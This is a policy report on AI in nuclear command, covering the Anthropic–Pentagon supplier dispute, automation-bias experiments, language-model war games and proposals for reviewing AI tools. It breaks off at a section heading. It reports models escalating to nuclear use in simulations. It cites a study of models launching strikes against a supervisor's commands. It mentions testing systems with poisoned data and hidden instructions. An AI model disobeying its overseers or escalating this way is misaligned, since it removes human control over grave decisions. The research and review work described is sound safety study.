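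The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers. If a company trained its model to refuse to rank nuclear targets and told the Pentagon so, the Pentagon could argue that the company was denying it a function. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* cautions that the government could now use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

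NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, also has rules for AI vendors. It requires systems to be controllable, which already counts against a system that its supplier could disable, but less clearly against a model with a known restriction. Such a model could still be reliable and controllable for every task the supplier allowed, as long as officers knew about the restriction before they depended on the model.

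### What the four companies have agreed to

The table compares the terms of the four main suppliers, using the California ruling and press reports from February and March 2026. A dash means those sources include no specific term.

| Company | "All lawful" uses | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare, but says it would support missile defence | – |
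| OpenAI | Accepted for unclassified work, officials said; announced a classified deal on 27 February | – | – |
| Google | Accepted for unclassified work, officials said | – | – |
| xAI | Accepted for unclassified and classified work, officials said | – | – |

The evidence about Anthropic is much better than the evidence about OpenAI, Google and xAI. Most of the reported information about those three companies comes from Pentagon officials, who were trying at the time to show that Anthropic was alone. Axios reported that all three had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Their contracts may include conditions that the officials did not mention, and the companies may have renegotiated them since. Anyone approving a particular use would need to read the current contract.

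OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the technology was not ready for many things and promised to work with the Pentagon on "technical safeguards", according to *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His criticism raises a fair question about who could see or change such a safeguard on a classified network, though he was a competitor who had just lost the business.

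Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much stricter than the court record suggests. He told CNBC in November that the company bars its software from "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and had insisted on keeping them for only two uses. Michael may have been thinking of earlier terms, or of a broad reading of "lethal autonomous warfare".

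None of the reported terms would clearly stop an officer from asking a language model to summarise satellite and radar reports for an attack assessment. Anthropic's policy allowed analysing foreign intelligence, and a summary that a person reads is not an autonomous weapon. A contract for "all lawful uses" would also allow such a summary, since no statute in force forbids it. The dispute was about what AI may do without human involvement, but in most plausible nuclear uses AI would provide information to a person.

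The terms would differ more if a state wanted software to launch nuclear weapons by itself. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would almost certainly cover that, although the company would have no technical means of enforcing it. A supplier that had accepted "all lawful uses" might have no contractual ground for objecting unless Congress had banned such a system or the contract contained a separate limit, because the American promise to keep a human in the loop is mainly policy rather than law.

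### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that democratically accountable officials should decide how the military uses force. Voters choose the President, who appoints the Secretary of Defense, and both answer to Congress and the courts, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. One official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officials also told Axios that the boundaries of the two prohibited uses were unclear, and that they could not negotiate each case with a supplier.

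Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. This matters especially in nuclear command, which has to work on the first attempt.

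Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in January that the company's proposed limits reflected how its models behave, including their "edge cases" and "failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess military operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supplier is normally free to warn that a component is unsuitable for a certain job and to decline to sell it for that job.

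Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees that generative AI is unreliable. She has argued that it makes too many mistakes for government agencies to let it control or guide any weapon. She put half the blame for the problem on Anthropic, for exaggerating what its models could do, and half on the Pentagon, for dismissing people who would have advised against "stupid uses of technology". If she is right, a supplier's warnings are useful evidence but its marketing is not.

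Anthropic can measure how often Claude invents a detail when it summarises a long document, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and does not know how officers use the answers. The Pentagon knows how it uses Claude but did not train it. A sensible decision about using AI to analyse launch-relevant data would need both kinds of knowledge, and the parties are less likely to share what they know if a frank warning can lead to a blacklisting.

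Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, raised a similar concern in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes invites a designation. The D.C. Circuit's view was that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, and the Pentagon's defenders can make the same argument. But banning a supplier from everyone else's contracts is a different penalty from ending its own. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought cancelling the contract would have been enough.

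The two principles conflict less when a supplier states its limits before the military depends on the model. The Pentagon can then buy another model, and elected officials still decide what the armed forces do, but this works only if a suitable alternative exists. In February an official admitted to Axios that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, so for a time Anthropic's refusal restricted the Pentagon's choices. Private companies would in effect be making policy if every leading supplier refused the same use, but if every supplier accepted all lawful uses, only the government's own limits would remain.

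Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that Congress should write these rules. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, it objected to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". A statute would apply to every supplier, remain in force after both men left their jobs, and be settled in public, unlike a contract. Several bills introduced in 2026, including Senator Gillibrand's, would set such limits.

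Legislation has its own weaknesses as a substitute for suppliers' terms. Members of Congress know less than the companies about how a particular model fails, and they could set weaker limits than a cautious supplier would. But if Congress banned AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, every contract that allows "all lawful uses" would exclude that use, even if the supplier hadn't asked for the exclusion.

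## How AI advice changes what people decide

A person who authorises a nuclear strike may not control the evidence and options behind the order, which most of the proposed AI tools would be used to prepare. Suppose a President orders a strike because a summary left out the one report that explained the other side's movements. The President chose freely, but the choice depended on an error that nobody in the conference could see. A reasonable test of control is whether the person could have noticed that the advice was wrong and still had the time and confidence to act on that knowledge.

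Some researchers give participants advice, some of it wrong, and count how often the participants follow it. Others put language models into simulated crises and record what the models choose. Researchers have rarely combined these methods, so there is little evidence on what a senior official would do with a model's recommendation in a nuclear crisis.

### How a summary can steer a decision

Suppose an adviser has to brief the President during a crisis, and software has reduced 400 intelligence reports to one page with three options. That page could mislead the adviser even if every sentence on it were true.

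Omission is the hardest problem to detect. If an AI summary leaves out a report that the other side announced a missile exercise last week, the adviser has no reason to ask about it. Framing affects how the adviser interprets the facts that are included. Missile launchers may leave their garrisons to prepare to fire or to hide from an attack, and calling the movement "mobilisation" favours the first reading. Ranking the options can also favour the first one, because a hurried reader tends to compare the others with it.

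False precision makes a guess look like a measurement. Readers are more likely to question "probably" than "83 percent likely", because the number suggests that someone calculated it. When AI quickly supplies finished options, staff may also never have the argument that would have exposed a bad assumption.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can make a person follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). An officer on a warning shift could believe a false warning of attack, or ignore an odd radar track because the software did not flag it.

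People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A rule telling officers always to distrust the software would not have helped that crew.

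An adviser who resists automation bias and reads a one-page summary sceptically still lacks any report the summary left out. The experiments on human judgement mostly test whether people accept a wrong answer they can check, which is an easier situation than the adviser's.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is based on a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail.

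After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of some aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants heard that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

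Reliance on the AI followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both survey questions testing knowledge of AI.

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

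| | Comparable public, 2022 | West Point cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and practice scores. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier researchers had mostly asked soldiers and cadets what they thought of AI, without observing how they used it.

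The cadets' advantage may come partly from their skill at the task. The public got 52 percent right in practice, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for skill relies on only five practice rounds, so it may not fully account for this difference.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than over-reliance. That figure probably overstates distrust because it counts anyone who kept their first answer, and the totals suggest that this includes people who already agreed with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

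Students looking at aircraft for a small amount of course credit differ greatly from generals on a missile attack conference. Generals have spent decades both questioning staff work and relying on it, so it is hard to predict whether they would do better or worse. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, other services, and mid-career and late-career officers. Their design also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

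A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If early-warning software were right on every ordinary day for ten years, its users would therefore learn to stop checking it, and they would have had little practice at disagreeing with it when it failed.

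Over-reliance on AI can also come from the rules. If a manual requires officers to treat any AI score above 95 as a confirmed attack, an officer who does so is following procedure. Training that officer to be more sceptical would change nothing unless someone rewrote the manual.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) began the modern series of crisis simulations. Eight copies of a model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and on rare occasions to nuclear use. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to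 give answers like the preferred ones.

Those models are now outdated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 follow-up study of 12 newer models. The study found similar behaviour, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and found that models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

The study that drew the most attention in 2026 was *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the early Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

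On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received written descriptions of the options but not their numerical scores.

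The table gives the highest level reached, as a share of the 14 sides each model played. Tactical use here means nuclear strikes on military targets. The last two rows exclude games in which a model played itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
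| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both did in 95 percent. Ninety-five percent of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use, and 76 percent reached the level of strategic threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes tactical use as "less common" than threats, but also quotes Payne's figure of 95 percent for tactical use. These can both be true if "less common" refers to individual models and the 95 percent counts games in which at least one side reached that level.

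Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves, and after 18 percent of those at or above tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the pre-crisis lines, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 more than the other two models. Without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use one of the six times it played a side, and it lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level all eight times and won six games. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record when it predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. On that turn, just before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called controlled and strictly limited to military targets.

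Payne's accident rule then turned those strikes into full strategic war. The rule gave any nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Full strategic war occurred three times, twice through this rule. Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war the other time, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The paper's main text makes clear that GPT-5.2 did not choose strategic war, although some footnotes say it did. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses its own title to show how easily a true statement about three events becomes an alarming headline.

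### Objections to the simulation, and Payne's answers

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded lost territory on that turn unless its opponent conceded more. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model could still win after many nuclear strikes. These incentives make the absence of concessions weaker evidence about the models' dispositions than it first appears.

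The scenarios also pushed the models in that direction. The text given to each model in the first-strike scenario included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". In the scenario about a threatened overthrow of the government, the text mentioned the nuclear taboo but followed it with "all options must be considered". Both scenarios had deadlines, whereas the open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power. Some of the apparent effect of deadlines may come from the more frightening scenarios in which they appeared.

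Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story, but he notes that each model behaved consistently across different scenarios with the same kind of time limit, which makes it less likely that one story caused the change. He answers the charge that Cold War profiles primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders by pointing out that the models received the same profiles, played both sides and still behaved very differently. The limitations he lists include the small number of games and the likelihood that newer versions would soon replace the models.

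There is another reason to be cautious about the 95 percent figure for tactical use. Payne's scale ranks two threats, to destroy cities and to launch a final strike, above the actual use of a tactical weapon. If the figure counts every move at or above that level, it may include games in which no one fired a weapon.

Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear crises with war games, make a more basic objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that such games exist to reveal how people reason under pressure, whereas games between models produce data about models. They also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly overstate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been published on how to accept a defeat. A model trained on that material would have a distorted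 picture of how leaders weigh the consequences.

Payne accepts much of this. In his paper he calls the subject machine psychology and says that AI simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. That is a fair reason to study them. But a model told to play a ruthless premier and win may behave differently when a staff officer asks it for three options and the risks of each.

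### The same question asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to the adviser's role by asking models to recommend what a named state should do. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They changed the state and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

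Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of escalation answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later version than the one Payne used, never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so newer models cannot fully explain the contrast with Payne's results.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne's headline figures count games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of such games would include nuclear use at least once. Payne's figure is still twice that. His games also gave models a history, an opponent and the possibility of losing, all absent from a single multiple-choice question, so the benchmark neither refutes nor replicates his result.

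For decision support, inconsistent answers between runs may matter more than the averages. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This happened on 13 percent of the prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of seeing that recommendation and cannot tell that it is unusual. Two command posts that put the same question to this model will receive conflicting advice about 32 percent of the time. During a conference, the participants might then spend minutes looking for a difference in the intelligence that does not exist.

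The state receiving the advice made a larger difference than the wording. On average, models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. The researchers note that some of this gap may reflect real doctrine, and their design cannot show that it is bias. Still, an analyst who used a model to predict what North Korea might do could get a forecast based more on the country's reputation than on the facts of the crisis.

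Three models made nuclear recommendations more often when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. An official who writes an anxious question may therefore get a more warlike answer from some models, and then take it as independent evidence that the anxiety is justified.

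The fixed answer options also limit these results. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force more or less often. Earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Those experts played the game themselves, without advice from a model.

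### Making the model more cautious

Users can change a model's recommendations without retraining it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

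| Change | Fall in the average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions disappeared from the game. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because governments will use them anyway and simple measures help. But they tested only one model from one starting scenario, which they list as a limitation.

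Payne's results are a reason to be cautious about the reflection prompts. His models had to assess the situation and the risk of miscalculation before every move, and they still escalated. The instructions in the two studies had different purposes, so reflection prompts may still help, but asking a model to think first is evidently not enough by itself to prevent escalation.

A lower escalation score is also a poor measure of good advice. Telling the model to consider de-escalation tilts its answer towards restraint whether or not the facts support it, and an adviser who did not know about the instruction could mistake the tilt for a conclusion drawn from the data. Lowering the temperature makes answers more alike without making them more accurate, and could hide differences between runs that would have shown the officer that the model's answers were unstable. In the benchmark, Gemini gave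 the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Helping people resist bad advice

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy. Their cadets study military technology and take courses on working with AI, and they followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. However, the experiment did not assign anyone to training, so it cannot show that the courses caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used a chatbot during that time. The researchers respond that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. The Dunning-Kruger pattern suggests that a short course could give officers just enough knowledge to be overconfident, but none of these studies tested this.

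Showing uncertainty had mixed results. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the AI adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. However, the label gave no indication of whether the advice was right, because the researchers chose that at random, and the cadets had no way to know this. Their response shows that a confidence label can change trained people's answers, but whether this helps or does harm depends on the label's accuracy. The experiment also did not test showing people a probability of attack, which is much more complex than a label about testing.

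Explanations can also fail. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent explanation beside an attack warning might therefore make officers less likely to look at the radar display.

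Another proposal is to hide the AI's view until the officer has recorded their own. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the AI's view, with 10 seconds or less to do so, and some still abandoned a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The cadets' 8.3 percent error rate therefore occurred with this safeguard in place. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiments did not measure how much the safeguard helped. The safeguard would also be hard to apply where software has already merged or summarised the data, because the officer's first opinion would depend on that software.

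An independent second analysis could catch omissions, which the other remedies mostly don't address, because an analyst who starts from the original reports might find one that the summary left out. If two officers each had an 8.3 percent chance of following a wrong recommendation and judged it separately, both would follow it less than 1 percent of the time. They would lose much of that benefit if they read the same summary or if one heard the other's opinion first, just as two sensors lose their independence when one model interprets both. Asking the same model again is a weaker check because it may repeat its mistake, though disagreement between runs is a useful warning.

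Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Jensen and colleagues tested a second human analysis. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step, and Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together over several exchanges. It would be important to vary the time available. A separate team could reread the reports overnight in a crisis that lasts days. With ten minutes left, an officer would need a second analysis that can be understood at a glance, such as the direct radar display.

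## How to approve a request for AI analysis of launch-relevant data

No known public US rule specifies who may ask an AI model about launch-relevant data during a crisis. Participants in a February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and no process for assessing proposals to expand its role. The gap apparently remained in early December 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) describes a "clear and urgent need" for frameworks, guidelines and technical standards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, argues that human launch authority needs operational safeguards and cannot remain only a broad political principle.

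STRATCOM already uses AI without such a rule. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that STRATCOM's commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. It is unclear from the quoted remark whether the data include attack warnings.

A classified directive, or the governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered for national security systems, may supply the missing rule. A search for newer rules may need to include "super intelligence" as well as "artificial intelligence", because President Trump ordered agencies in September to use "super intelligence" in most official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Without a specific rule, an official has to base an approval on general controls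 for nuclear information and computers, published proposals, and inference.

### Existing controls on nuclear-related computing

The controls in this table are existing public rules or established practice. They apply whether or not a system uses AI.

| Control | What the office decides | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Classification and need-to-know | Whether a person may see the information | The person's agency grants the clearance; the holder of the information normally judges the need |
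| Restricted Data | Whether the information concerns nuclear weapons themselves, and who may see it | Department of Energy, jointly with the Department of Defense for some military data |
| Permission to operate | Whether a system is secure enough for a network | The network's authorising official |
| Nuclear certification | Whether equipment or software meets the safety and control standards for nuclear missions | The armed service that uses it |
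| Control of warning systems | Whether a component or procedure may change | STRATCOM's missile-warning manager and control boards |
| Weapons laboratory computing | Whether a project may use a given model and data | The National Nuclear Security Administration and laboratory managers |

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, a person needs a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know before seeing classified information. An AI system complicates this because it can search files that no single officer would normally open together. Its summary may also need a higher classification than any of the files it draws on. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), by Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute research group, reports that when STRATCOM released a 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, it withheld some unclassified passages because together they would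 have revealed classified relationships.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which includes information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has classified it. A satellite's infrared reading would normally be ordinary classified information, but a strike plan that lists the number and yield of warheads may contain "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified despite its name. If a language model searched an archive containing both kinds, it could include weapons data in a summary for an officer who had no right to see it.

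Permission to operate means that a senior official has formally accepted the security risk of running a system on a particular network. It covers the system and its stated purpose. An official who approves a language model for drafting memos has not judged whether it would summarise a missile warning reliably.

Nuclear certification is stricter. In the Air Force, a nuclear weapons centre manages the process and the Air Force Safety Center judges the safety of the design. For the most critical software, an organisation independent of the developer searches for faults that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. This works when engineers can read a program's instructions line by line, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training, so reading its code would reveal little about what it might write. A tool that only summarises text might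 also fall outside certification, because it cannot arm or launch anything.

The closest public rule for a warning centre is a 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which Hayes (2026) describes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. STRATCOM may have replaced it since. The instruction makes the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office responsible for strictly controlling the systems and procedures that carry warning data to the President. Operations review boards and configuration control boards help enforce that control. An AI tool that summarised warning messages would change both the system and the procedure, so these boards seem like the natural place to send a request, although their rules predate modern language models.

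The nuclear weapons laboratories already run commercial models. In January 2025, OpenAI announced it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The company said its security-cleared staff would advise on safety as part of a selective review of uses. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, also uses AI to simulate warheads and study how they age, according to the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. The memo rates this work as a lower operational risk than early warning, but notes that an insecure model could leak technical data about weapons.

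Approval to use AI analysis at a laboratory does not extend to a warning centre. A physicist can check a simulation against old test data over several weeks and discard a bad result, whereas a watch officer may have a few minutes and no comparable attack to check the analysis against.

### Proposals for reviewing AI in nuclear systems

The Federation of American Scientists' memo, by a policy fellow, proposes a standard risk assessment for AI used in nuclear command, control and communications and in the care of the nuclear stockpile. The Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, would write it together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then put it into effect. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the digital office to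 the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates weapons programmes between the defence and energy departments, either as members or on a subcommittee.

Assessors would measure how often a model invents information, testing it on data similar to what it would handle in service. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators still oversaw it. They would also attack the system, for example by feeding it poisoned training data or instructions hidden in a document.

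This is a plan for writing a framework, so it doesn't set a pass mark or prohibit any specific use. It also gives STRATCOM a large role in judging tools that STRATCOM wants. The command understands the work better than anyone, but an independent tester would have less reason to overlook a bad result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) draws on a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists and lists policy options, which the participants did not individually endorse. Under these options, AI could not hold launch authority, and decision-support tools would have tightly bounded roles. Agencies would first use AI for work such as maintenance, logistics and image sorting. They would also set up "firebreaks" to stop tools from drifting into riskier functions, requiring a new review, tests and authorisation before each move.

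The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, is named after a similar idea. Its organisers consider the American rule about positive human action necessary but not enough to prevent every kind of accident. They plan to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The project's description does not list the policies.

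Other proposals deal with parts of the problem. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that military officials report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against automated retaliatory launch. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, while people keep their role in launch decisions. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He prefers a 2021 national commission's narrower recommendation to restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

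| Proposal | Would prohibit | Would permit | Would review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, memo | No specific use | – | Invented content, human oversight and security |
| Federation of American Scientists, roundtable | AI launch authority; unbounded autonomous use of force | Maintenance, logistics, image sorting and some verification work | Each nuclear use, and any move to a riskier function |
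| European Leadership Network, Firebreaks | – | – | Proposed safeguards, through exercises and expert feedback |
| Arms Control Association | – | – | AI tools in use, through reports and audits |
| NTI | Automated retaliatory launch | – | – |
| Peters | Less human involvement in launch decisions | Language models for studying escalation | – |
| McGuire | AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, subject to how a rule defines them | AI throughout NC3 otherwise | – |

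The proposals agree about launch authority but differ on the information that comes before a launch. The Federation's two proposals would put an AI summary of a satellite detection through several tests. McGuire's approach would probably allow the summary unless someone defined it as part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would require a senior official's signature if its category of high-consequence uses covered the tool.

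The marking this review requires is affordable. If two specialists each spent 10 minutes marking every one of 3,000 test summaries, they would need 1,000 hours in total for each version of the model. If the supplier updated the model every quarter, that would be 4,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Realistic classified test cases and a separate place to run them would probably cost much more. NORAD's request for a separate test computer went unfunded until after the false alarm of 1979.

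Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because an adversary who knew which questions a tool accepts, or how it ranks reports, could use that knowledge to plan a deception. Auditors would also need security clearances, and few people both hold them and understand language models. But officials could publish the name of the approving office, the types of test and the number of tools in use without revealing any prompts. STRATCOM released its 111-page warning instruction with parts blacked out, but Hayes could still describe who controls changes to the system.

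Officials also worry that review is too slow. In a memorandum on drone defences, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon tells approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and aims to cut some approvals from months to days or weeks. Delay can leave people without a useful tool. However, a mistake in drone defence has very different consequences from a mistaken attack warning, and a review completed before a tool enters service takes no time away from a watch officer. The lasting drawback of slow approval is that officers may use an older model, though for a narrow job, a model with known faults may be safer than a new one whose faults are unknown.

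### The steps of an approval

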